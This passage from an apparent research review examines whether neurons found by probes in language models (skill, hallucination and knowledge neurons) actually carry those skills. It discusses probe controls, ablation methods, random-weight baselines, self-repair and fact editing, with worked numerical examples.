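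| Selected neurons with a close substitute (correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron) | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap when the search is repeated on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Fall in accuracy when the neurons are switched off | No larger than for random neurons in the same layers | 2.4 points (random: 1.4) | Not tested in Gemma | Not tested in Gemma |
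| Overlap with the set found on another collection | At or near zero | 0.29 with biomedical | 0.00 with search engine | 0.08 with trivia |

Cavus and colleagues describe their cut-offs as rough guidelines. The results of the first three checks are still clear, because only the biomedical overlap of 0.69 comes close to passing.

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute. Searching 348,160 neurons for a match will always turn up some correlation by chance, but not one this large. Even if filtering had left only 200 unrelated examples, the highest chance correlation would be about 0.33. However, the result lacks a base rate for neurons in general. If most neurons in the model have a close substitute, H-Neurons are as replaceable as the rest.

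The overlap of 0.47 for trivia means that two searches shared about six neurons out of ten. Resampling partly explains why they didn't share more, since a resampled dataset repeats some examples and contains only about 63% of the originals. But *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found almost the same overlap, an average of 0.467 over 60 experiments, just by retraining its probes with different random seeds. The paper treats this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. This is reasonable because unrelated sets of this kind would hardly overlap, but a different set of neurons can still carry a real signal each time.

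Going by the example of A and B, large groups of similar neurons should lead to low agreement with the L2 ranking. An L2 penalty divides the weight among the whole group, so each member gets only a small share and can rank below a neuron from a smaller group. The check is therefore good at revealing substitutes, but it can't show that the L1 probe's selection was poor.

### How far the detection result holds up

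Cavus and colleagues confirm that a few neurons can detect false answers. The AUROC in Gemma was 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for search-engine questions. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower, at 0.74, 0.96 and 0.61. Gemma's lowest score was also unsteady, rising to 0.70 in a second run on the search-engine questions.

They write that their results exceed the original ones on trivia and biomedical questions, but the comparison mixes two measures. Their figures are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figures are the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. A fairer comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true and on false answers, for probes trained on trivia in both studies. For the original study, this comparison uses the results for Gemma-3-4B, where true and false answers were equally common.

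| Questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| Biomedical | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| Search engine | 70.7% | 65.3% |

On this measure the replication does better on one collection and worse on two, which is still a successful replication of detection.

The tests across collections show why detection is weak evidence of location. The biomedical and search-engine probes had no neurons in common, but the biomedical probe ranked false answers to search-engine questions above true ones with an AUROC of 0.65, and the search-engine probe reached 0.81 on biomedical questions. Different neurons must therefore carry overlapping information. The thresholds transferred badly, with balanced accuracy of only 50% and 54% in these two tests. Most of the loss for the search-engine probe was therefore drift that a new threshold could repair.

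The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than random sets would. One of them, in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's biomedical set. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it further, but warn that it may merely represent a group of similar neurons.

The causal evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, only one point further than switching off random neurons in the same layers, which lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points, while switching off random neurons raised it by 1.8. The significance test compares the model with the selected neurons switched off to the intact model, so it doesn't establish that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

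The two studies also switched off different sets of neurons. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights, which are more active when an answer is false. Cavus and colleagues included every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their sets could also contain neurons that are more active when the answer is true. The small effect is therefore a poor test of the claim about over-compliance. It better indicates how much the model depends on nine neurons when close substitutes remain in place. Cavus and colleagues propose switching off substitutes as a control but haven't yet done so.

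They conclude that researchers should test separately whether neurons detect a behaviour and whether the behaviour is located in them. The same applies to skill neurons, though the signs of the problem differ. Ranking neurons by predictivity doesn't remove near-duplicates, so the top 2% of RoBERTa's neurons, about 740, may contain many near-copies of a much smaller number of signals.

### What a high score can come from

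A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the model's skill. Cavus and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang, who showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that probes can be very accurate even on tasks with random labels.

A control task gives each word a random label and keeps it the same throughout. "Film" might be in class 1 and "plot" in class 2 wherever they appear. The model can't have learned these classes, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself, by recognising the words in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

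selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a large probe might label parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random classes with 92%, while a simple one scores 95% and 70%. The simple probe is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 5, so its accuracy is better evidence about the model.

A single neuron with a threshold can't memorise a vocabulary, but a search for skill neurons can still find a good match by luck because it chooses from millions of combinations of neuron and prompt vector. Shuffling the reviews' labels would measure how much luck adds, but it would leave no real pattern for a neuron to find. A closer match to a control task would be to pick words at random and label each review by whether it contains one of them. If the best neuron predicted these labels with 85% accuracy, 91.6% on sentiment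 would be much less impressive. Wang and colleagues compared trained models with random-weight ones but did not run a test of this kind.

Control tasks don't catch every misleading cue. One of the six subjects in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* is the sentiment of financial news, where the probe predicts whether the model classified a sentence wrongly. If the model calls nearly everything neutral, its mistakes will be the clearly positive and negative sentences, and a neuron that responds to strong sentiment will look like a hallucination neuron. That neuron would predict mistakes well on financial news but fail on law or science. This might partly explain why the paper's probes did well on their own subject and poorly on others, though the paper doesn't test it.

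### Good rankings and good probes

Even a fair score can mislead a researcher about which neurons are best. The usual procedure is to rank the neurons, train a probe on the top ones and report its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe. They separated the two by combining several rankings with several probes.

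The table shows why this matters, with invented accuracies for sets of 50 neurons.

| Neurons | Probe X | Probe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 by ranking 1 | 90% | 78% |
| Top 50 by ranking 2 | 88% | 74% |
| Random 50 | 84% | 60% |

Ranking 1 is better with either probe. But if one team publishes ranking 1 with probe Y and another publishes ranking 2 with probe X, readers will compare 78% with 88% and conclude that ranking 2 is better. The last row shows how much of each score comes from the ranking. With probe X, carefully chosen neurons score only 4 to 6 points higher than random ones.

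Gao and colleagues made the right comparison by training the same kind of probe on H-Neurons and on an equal number of random neurons. On trivia, the H-Neuron probe scored 14 to 20 points higher. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't mean H-Neurons are the only good choice.

Even a good ranking can pick out neurons that encode information the model doesn't use. A better probe doesn't solve this, since a probe only reads activations.

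### When random neurons also work

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give a clear example of information that careful selection finds easily but that is also present almost everywhere. Their "neurons" are hidden-state coordinates in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained probes to tell the copies from the originals.

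The probes probably detected grammar and not just signs of damage. Although they were trained only on these crude errors, they also separated correct from incorrect sentences in collections written to test grammar. On BLiMP, which contains errors such as "The cats licked itself", the probes' AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for the probability that the model gave each sentence. The probes did worse than the probabilities when the sentences were all grammatical but differed in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award versus an actor winning a battle. A probe that only detected odd sentences should have done well there too.

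Wang, Qiu and colleagues then used an L1 penalty to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of the coordinates from all layers, and retrained a probe on them with an L2 penalty. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on 30 random sets of each size. Probes on the selected coordinates performed well even with only about ten of them. Probes on random sets also performed clearly better than chance, and the selected coordinates' advantage over them was largest when the sets were smallest.

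A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose that each random coordinate separates good sentences from bad ones by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and that the coordinates' errors are independent. A probe that adds up k of them separates the sentences by 0.3 × √k standard deviations. Its AUROC is then 0.58 with one coordinate, 0.75 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. If each selected coordinate separates the sentences by 0.8 standard deviations, the AUROC is 0.71 with one, 0.96 with ten and nearly perfect with a hundred. The advantage of selection is therefore large for ten coordinates and almost gone for a hundred. Real coordinates are correlated, so the scores would rise more slowly.

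The researchers conclude that the signal is spread over most layers and that grammaticality could be localised to a handful of neurons. The second conclusion is too strong if it means that the model stores its knowledge of grammar in those neurons. The experiment shows that a probe can detect grammaticality from a handful of coordinates, but it doesn't test whether the model needs them.

### Neurons in models that have learned nothing

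A more demanding comparison applies the same method to a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activations. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised all the weights in some copies, and kept the learned word vectors but randomised the rest in others.

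For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe what activated each one, and tested whether a language model could use the description to recognise the tokens that activated it. In the largest Pythia model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. They were nearly useless only when every word received a new random vector each time it appeared. In small models, the trained model had a clearer advantage.

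However, features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network largely preserves structure already present in text. If "goal" always produces the same vector, some part of the network will respond to "goal", and a reader can easily describe what that part responds to. Being easy to describe is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects a skill the model has learned.

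Wang and colleagues also tested models with random weights, and the results show that this applies to predictive neurons too. The table compares the best neurons in those models with an estimate, also made for this report, of what luck alone would give on datasets of the same sizes.

| Dataset | Luck alone (at most) | Random-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 54% | 58.0% |
| QNLI | 52% | 54.3% |
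| AG News | 52% | 62.7% |
| DBpedia | 52% | 60.9% |

The excess over luck is largest on the two topic tasks, as expected if a random network preserves information about which words a text contains. Words such as "match" and "shares" separate sport from business quite well, but deciding whether a passage answers a question takes more than recognising words. A pre-trained model's margin over a random-weight one is therefore better evidence of learning than its margin over 50%.

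## Does switching the neurons off show that the model uses them?

Neurons that reflect real learning may still play no part in the model's answers. Researchers can test this by ablating the neurons, but how to interpret the results depends on how they change the activations and which other neurons they change for comparison.

### Four ways to disturb a neuron

| Intervention | New activation | Assumption |
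|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | The old activation plus a random number | The noise is large compared with the differences that carry the skill |
| Zeroing | 0 | Zero carries no information about the answer |
| Mean ablation | The average over many inputs | The average suits every input, so only the variation is lost |
| Copying | The activation from another input | The two inputs differ only in what matters for the task |

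Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these interventions on a single scale. They pair each input x with a partner x′ that has the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint of the neuron's two activations and Δ = a(x′) − a(x) is the difference between them, setting the activation to v gives a "dose" of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal activation and −1 at the partner's. At 0, the activation is halfway between the two and favours neither answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "a moving film", 1.0 on "a boring film" and 1.4 on average over all reviews.

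| Intervention | Dose on the positive review | Dose on the negative review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copying from the partner | −1 | −1 |
| Zeroing | −3 | 3 |

Mean ablation removes nearly all of this neuron's information, and copying replaces it with the wrong information. Zeroing instead pushes the model strongly towards "negative" on both reviews, which hurts on the first and helps on the second.

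The choice of intervention makes a large difference. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares three interventions in Qwen2.5-32B by disturbing the top neurons for one task and measuring the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Copying | Mean ablation | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
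| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Copying did about three to eight times as much damage as mean ablation on the same neurons, so the size of a drop can't be compared between papers that use different interventions. But all three methods did less damage to tasks in other domains, where the average losses were 0.4 to 3.6 points.

Noise gives a random dose with a standard deviation of 2σ/|Δ|, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In Wang and colleagues' test of skill neurons, σ was 0.1. For the neuron above, the dose would have a standard deviation of 0.2, which would barely disturb it. For a neuron whose activations differ by 0.1 instead of 1.0, the standard deviation would be 2, and about one review in six would get a dose beyond the partner's value.

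The same noise can affect RoBERTa and T5 differently, and one reason is that their neurons' activations can differ in scale. T5-base uses ReLU, so one could multiply a neuron's input weights by ten and divide its output weights by ten without changing any of the model's answers. Noise of 0.1 on that neuron's activation would then disturb the layer's output only a tenth as much. The size of the noise should therefore be judged relative to the neuron's usual range.

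The two models also differ in how many neurons are silent. Many of T5's neurons are inactive, so zeroing random ones usually changes nothing. Adding noise gives these inactive neurons nonzero values, half of them negative, which ReLU never produces. RoBERTa uses GELU, a smooth function whose output is rarely exactly zero and can be as low as about −0.17, so small noise often leaves a neuron within its normal range. Ackermann and Ohmer zeroed neurons in both models, while Wang and colleagues added noise, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly.

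### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Neurons are necessary for a task if the model does worse without them, sufficient if it can do the task with little else, and specific if losing them harms that task more than others. Suppose a model scores 92% on judging the sentiment of film reviews and 86% on inference. If switching off 100 neurons lowers these scores to 60% and 85%, the neurons are necessary for the sentiment task and fairly specific to it. If both scores fall to 50%, the neurons are necessary for both tasks, but they may have nothing to do with sentiment. Neither result shows that the 100 neurons are sufficient, because all the other neurons were still working. Wang and colleagues' pruned model comes closer to a test of sufficiency, though it kept three layers intact and used newly trained prompts.

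Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of neurons that are necessary but not specific to one skill in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They looked for units that are among the most active on four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. Their "neurons" are rows or columns of any weight matrix, including those in the attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found 90 such "keystone neurons", or 0.0072% of the total. Zeroing them lowered the model's score to 0 on all four benchmarks, while zeroing 90 random units lowered its score on the MMLU exam questions only from 71.3% to 70.6%.

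MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 0 means the model no longer gave usable answers. Its perplexity on ordinary web text also rose from 12 to 522. Mean ablation, which fixes the keystone neurons at their average activations, also lowered every score to 0, so it doesn't prevent this kind of collapse.

When Ji and colleagues repeated the search for keystone neurons with five separate groups of prompts, the sets overlapped by 97% on average in this model and by at least 74% in the others. A set of neurons can therefore stay largely the same under new prompts and be essential to the model without representing any particular skill.

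### What to compare the damage with

Comparing keystone neurons with random ones shows that they are unusual, but they are not specific to any one task. Random neurons are a weak control because most are less active than the neurons a search selects. They may also lie in less important layers or have smaller output weights. Wang and colleagues and Ackermann and Ohmer compared skill neurons only with random ones, so some of the extra damage they found may come from differences like these.

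A better control uses other neurons that match the selected ones on such properties. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes such a control for individual weights. The researchers sorted the weights in each matrix into ten groups by size, counted the targeted weights in each group, and drew the same number of other weights from that group. One could do the same for neurons by sorting those in each layer by average activation.

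Some effects remain after this kind of matching. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that removing features that respond to a single token in Gemma-2-2B did more damage than removing other features with similar activations, even among the quarter of features with the weakest activations. Other effects shrink, such as that of an attention head *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found in Gemma 4 31B. Removing it did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with similarly large output weights.

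Correlation between neurons also matters when researchers switch off many at once. Suppose each of 100 neurons changes the layer's output by one unit when it is zeroed. If the neurons are near-copies, the changes point in the same direction and add up to 100 units. If they are unrelated, the changes partly cancel and total only about √100, or 10 units. Selecting neurons by predictivity favours groups that respond alike, so random neurons could change the output by only a tenth as much, even if they match the selected ones in layer and activation. A fair control would use neurons that are as correlated with one another as the selected ones are.

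Li, Pang and colleagues double the activations of neurons that seem to help with a task and zero those that seem to hinder it. If accuracy rises, the neurons probably affect the task, because general damage seldom improves a model.

These controls don't help if the code disturbs the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compares two ways of coding the same ablation in GPT-2 small. An attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, then mixes them by multiplying by a matrix. The correct code zeroes a head's output before the mixing. The faulty version, which Huang found in existing code, zeroes an equally long stretch of numbers after the mixing, when each number already contains something from every head. On a task that required copying a word, the effects of the 144 heads under the two versions had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two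 versions shared none of their five most important heads.

The same mistake is possible with neurons. Each feed-forward layer in RoBERTa-base turns 3,072 activations into 768 output coordinates. Zeroing activation 50 switches off neuron 50, but zeroing output coordinate 50 removes one coordinate of every neuron's contribution to the layer's output.

Using the correct code, Huang selected the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Switching off one of them lowered the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with 3% for random heads and 5% for other heads from the same layers. The evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was much weaker. They affected copying more than arithmetic, by a wider margin than random heads did, but the difference in margins could have been chance (p = 0.078) and was smaller in a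 larger repeat (p = 0.27).

Huang measured the probability of the right answer because accuracy would have hidden much of this. GPT-2 small got every arithmetic problem wrong, so its accuracy there couldn't fall. It copied 99.5% of the words correctly, so the probability of the right word could fall a lot before the model made a mistake. The same problem limits Ackermann and Ohmer's test of RoBERTa on adversarial text.

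### Do the neurons serve one task or many?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used circuits to compare neurons with larger units. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used gradients to find the most important 10% of units. They then zeroed the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the units, and once with individual neurons.

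They measured necessity as

(accuracy with random units off − accuracy with the task's units off) / accuracy of the intact model

The random units matched the task's units in number and type. The specificity test compared how much performance on a task fell when its own units were switched off with how much it fell when the units of the other five tasks were switched off.

| Measure | Heads and layers | Neurons |
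|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's units that recur across the task (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra damage from losing the task's own units | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The heads and layers that recur from example to example are the same ones for nearly every task. The recurring neurons are much more specific to a task, but they are only a small part of what matters on any one example. Each example's top 10% contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, and only about 900 to 1,400 of them recur. That is still far more than chance would produce, because practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples if each example's 10% were chosen at random.

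A search that combines many examples can find neurons that matter for one task and not for others, but the exact set depends heavily on the method. The neurons that Li and Subramani's two gradient methods selected for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.16. In one of the six tasks, working out who receives an object in a sentence, removing the recurring neurons had no effect on accuracy.

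*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* also found neurons specific to a type of task, in much larger models. Disturbing the top neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5 points on reasoning tasks. Disturbing the top neurons for a social reasoning task lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social reasoning tasks and 2.0 points on tasks outside that domain, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.074). Each task has its own prompt, so the losses within a domain are also evidence that neurons found with one prompt affect accuracy under another. They don't isolate the effect of wording, because the task changes too.

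The damage was most specific to a domain when the researchers disturbed few neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, disturbing the top 0.1% of neurons caused a loss of 18.3 points in their own domain and 2.0 points in others, a ratio of about nine. For the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of only 2.6. Neurons lower in the ranking evidently support more general processing.

### Testing neurons on a second benchmark

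A more demanding test is to choose neurons on one benchmark and switch them off on another that requires the same skill. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, did this for programming and mathematics. Their method scores a neuron by how much it adds to its layer's output:

e = a × (v · d)

Here a is the neuron's activation, v is its output vector, and d is the layer's output scaled to a length of 1. If a is 1.5, v is (0, 3) and the layer's output is (3, 4), then the output has a length of 5, d is (0.6, 0.8), and the neuron's score is 1.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. The scores of all the neurons in the layer add up to the length of the output, which is 5 in this example. A neuron gets a negative score if its contribution points against the layer's output.

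The method averages e over all the tokens the model writes and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so a neuron that contributes steadily ranks above one that has the same average but contributes in occasional bursts. The programming benchmark MBPP+ has only 378 problems but gave 98,560 token positions. With that many, the penalty is about half a percent of the standard deviation, so the ranking mostly follows the average. The method also skips neurons that score highly on Wikipedia text, to leave out neurons needed for text of any kind.

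Wang, Liu and colleagues used MBPP+ to choose code neurons and MATH-500 to choose maths neurons. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent after they zeroed the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer.

| Benchmark | Intact model | Code neurons off | Maths neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (code) | 82.3 | 3.2 | 70.2 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 83.5 | 1.2 | 67.5 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 94.4 | 85.4 | 29.0 |
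| AMC (maths) | 87.3 | 75.1 | 11.9 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.4 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.5 | 52.5 | 40.4 |

Neither HumanEval+ nor AMC was used to select the neurons, so this is strong evidence that the neurons' causal effect carries over to new problems. The results for mathematics were similar in two larger models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

The study has no control with random neurons, but some of its alternative rankings partly serve as one. Zeroing the neurons with the steadiest contributions relative to their variation, again 1% per layer, didn't lower accuracy on either code benchmark, so removing 1% of neurons doesn't always cause the collapse. But zeroing neurons ranked simply by average activation, with the same filter, lowered the two code scores to 11.4% and 12.2%. Much of the collapse may therefore come from removing neurons that are also important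 for ordinary text.

Results without the filter support this. Zeroing just five neurons per layer, chosen on MBPP+, lowered the HumanEval+ score from 83.5% to 0% but the MBPP+ score only to 74.3%. A loss of programming skill should show on both benchmarks, so the neurons probably matter for something specific to HumanEval+, such as the form of the answer. The same ablation raised perplexity by 264% on MBPP+ and by 741% on Wikipedia text. When the filter was used and the top 1% of neurons were zeroed, the increases were 77% and 3%.

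The skill doesn't lie in only a few neurons either. One percent per layer is about 3,500 neurons in total. Zeroing about 350 left HumanEval+ at 82.9% and MBPP+ at 75.9%. The scores fell gradually as the number of zeroed neurons rose.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested how many problems the search needs. They compared the top 1% of neurons found using fewer problems with the top 1% found using all 378.

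| Problems used | Jaccard overlap with the full search |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.89 |
| 300 | 0.92 |

These overlaps make the selection look somewhat more stable than it is, because each smaller set of problems is part of the full one. They also don't show whether the selection stays stable when the prompt changes, because the researchers didn't test that.

In a narrower experiment, they looked for neurons behind the model's use of "comprehensions", short Python expressions that build a list from another list. After they zeroed ten neurons per layer, the number of MBPP+ answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. They write that the programs largely kept working, but they checked this only for programs that still used a comprehension. Their examples include broken programs, such as a function that should square every number in a list but returns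 `[num**2]`, with the loop missing. The ablation seems to have damaged the model's ability to write comprehensions as well as its tendency to use them.

### When nothing breaks

A model can also use a neuron and still answer correctly when that neuron is switched off. One reason is that other neurons carry the same signal, as with the six neurons behind "an" that Shilov and colleagues found.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. A sparse probe selected five units that predicted whether the model's answers were right. Disabling any one of them or forcing it to extreme values changed nothing. Disabling all five lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, while disabling five random units had no effect.

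Mann and colleagues conclude that a small circuit encodes reliability, but the drop is only four questions. Even if just four answers changed, all from right to wrong, four changes would all go the same way by chance about one time in eight. Their "neurons" also appear to be hidden-state coordinates, since they count them as a share of the hidden state's size. In a second model, Qwen2-VL, they could bypass the whole feed-forward part of the layer they studied without lowering accuracy, so we learn little about a few units in that layer from finding that switching them off has no effect.

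The rest of the model may also compensate for the neurons that are switched off. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's contribution changed to partly offset the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual attention heads in several families of models. The repair was incomplete, though it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcorrected. A component could therefore seem important under one wording and unimportant under another only because the model compensated better under the second.

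Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. Before a model chooses a word, it rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so removing one contribution can make the others larger. Some late neurons also normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes, and they cancel less when that head is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the neurons in the second case always oppose the earlier signal, and that the ablation only removes what they were opposing. They tested this in four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons. Replacing their values with those from a matching statement with the opposite answer removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

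They then gave the core neurons different doses and measured how much other units supported the right verdict. If a unit switched on only in an emergency, its support should stay flat and then jump. If it always responded in proportion, its support should follow a straight line:

support = b + γ × dose

A unit with a negative γ, called a "counterweight", opposes the core neurons more when their signal is stronger. Of 81 units downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 well.

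This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though five doses can't rule out a gentle curve. The share of counterweights may be different among neurons in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Attention heads can show the same pattern. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test from a known circuit followed a straight line, and all seven acted as counterweights.

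Whichever explanation is right, compensation makes a neuron look less important than it is. Suppose a model scores the right answer 2.5 units above the wrong one. A skill neuron adds 2.0 to this gap, a counterweight subtracts 0.5, and the rest of the model adds 1.0. Switching off the skill neuron also removes the counterweight's effect, so the gap falls to 1.0. The measured effect is 1.5 instead of 2.0. The right answer still scores higher, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

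### Does a successful edit settle the matter?

Editing is in one way a stricter test than ablation, because the model has to give a particular new answer, not just a wrong one. Besides suppressing and amplifying knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues used them to update and erase facts without retraining the model. They took this as further evidence that the neurons store the facts.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* objects that such edits often change the probabilities without changing the model's answer. The edits' success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%, which the paper considers too low to support the claim that the neurons store knowledge. It also argues that the edits exploit shallow cues.

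However, an edit can fail even when the neurons affect the answer. If an edit lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 80% to 50% and raises that of "Cork" from 5% to 35%, it counts as a failure because "Dublin" is still the more likely answer. The low success rates are therefore evidence against these neurons holding the whole fact, but not against the model using them. The critique itself found that the effects on grammar were concentrated in very few neurons, including one plural neuron that appeared in every determiner-noun pair tested.

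A successful edit would not settle the question either, because, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out, it doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or the best one available. The paper tested causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores the model's hidden states one place at a time to see which restores the answer. The layers where causal tracing located facts were a poor guide to where editing would succeed. This can happen because an edit in one layer can override information that comes from another. The comparison involved whole layers, so it doesn't directly test knowledge neurons.

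More recent work again supports finding neurons before editing. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of layers. On a set of invented changes to facts, its edits succeeded more often than those of other methods that locate a fact first. They also carried over better to related questions and did less harm to unrelated facts, though the model's text was somewhat less fluent. This shows that locating neurons can be useful for editing, but not that the model originally stored the fact in those neurons, for the reasons given in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

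Chen and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They think the neurons a model uses for a fact depend on how the question is worded, and they report that an editing method based on this idea works. If they are right, editing the neurons found with "The capital of Ireland is" could change how the model completes that sentence but not its answer when asked which city the Irish government sits in.

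## Why might a neuron do one job under one prompt and another under the next?

Chen and colleagues think that a fact's neurons depend on the wording of the question, which leaves open how a wording could have that effect. A prompt can't change a neuron's weights. It can only change the neuron's activation and what later layers do with its output. For the film-review neuron, a rough formula for the effect under prompt p is

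effect(p) = Δa(p) × g(p)

Δa is the neuron's average activation on positive reviews minus its average on negative ones, and g is how far one unit of activation moves the model towards the answer "positive". Predictive transfer depends on how large Δa is compared with how much the activation varies among reviews with the same label, while causal transfer depends on the product of Δa and g.

### Four mechanisms and their predictions

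A neuron may have several unrelated jobs. Suppose the film-review neuron also responds to dates. Under the original prompt, Δa is 2 and the activations for each label have a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 if they follow a normal distribution. A new prompt that also asks when the film came out might make the neuron respond to the dates in some reviews. If this adds 3 to the variance for each label, the standard deviation doubles and the AUROC falls to 0.76. The neuron would drop in the ranking, but its average effect on the answer would stay the same because Δa and g haven't changed. If the date is in the prompt itself, the activation may rise equally for every review, which would change only the threshold.

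A neuron may also have one output effect that is useful in many contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which promotes "John" when the model is asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is asked about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. In the review task, a similar neuron might promote the word "positive". It should keep its role if only the question changes, but lose it if the model has to answer with a number of stars. When Wang and colleagues used random label words, the ranking of all neurons hardly changed, so most neurons probably don't work this way, but a few at the top still could.

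A skill can also be spread over redundant neurons. Suppose that 1,000 neurons carry nearly the same sentiment signal and a search keeps 100 of them by chance. Two searches will then share about 10 of the 190 distinct neurons they find, an overlap of 0.05, whether or not the prompt changes. The neurons from either search predict sentiment under both prompts. Ablating them removes about a tenth of the signal under each prompt, so their effect carries over but is small.

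Finally, earlier layers may route differently worded prompts along different paths. A new wording might keep the sentiment signal from reaching the neuron, which would bring Δa close to zero. Or the signal might still reach the neuron while later layers take the answer from other parts of the model. If Δa stays at 2 and g falls from 1.5 to 0.1, the neuron's activation predicts sentiment as well as before, but its effect drops from 3 to 0.2.

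| Mechanism | Selection stability | Predictive transfer | Causal transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several unrelated jobs | Low if the new prompt activates another job | Reduced, or the threshold drifts | Mostly kept |
| One output, many contexts | High for a new question, low for new answer words | High for a new question, low for new answer words | High for a new question, low for new answer words |
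| Redundant neurons | Low, even under the same prompt | High | Kept, but small |
| Different paths | Low only when the prompt changes | High or low, depending on where the paths divide | Low |

### Evidence that prompts take different paths

The evidence for different paths comes from circuits and attention heads, not from individual neurons. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence in a verb-agreement task in GPT-2 small. Circuits for sentences built on different templates had little in common. Earlier studies usually averaged over several templates, which hides such differences. Because the number of templates is unlimited, the paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find.

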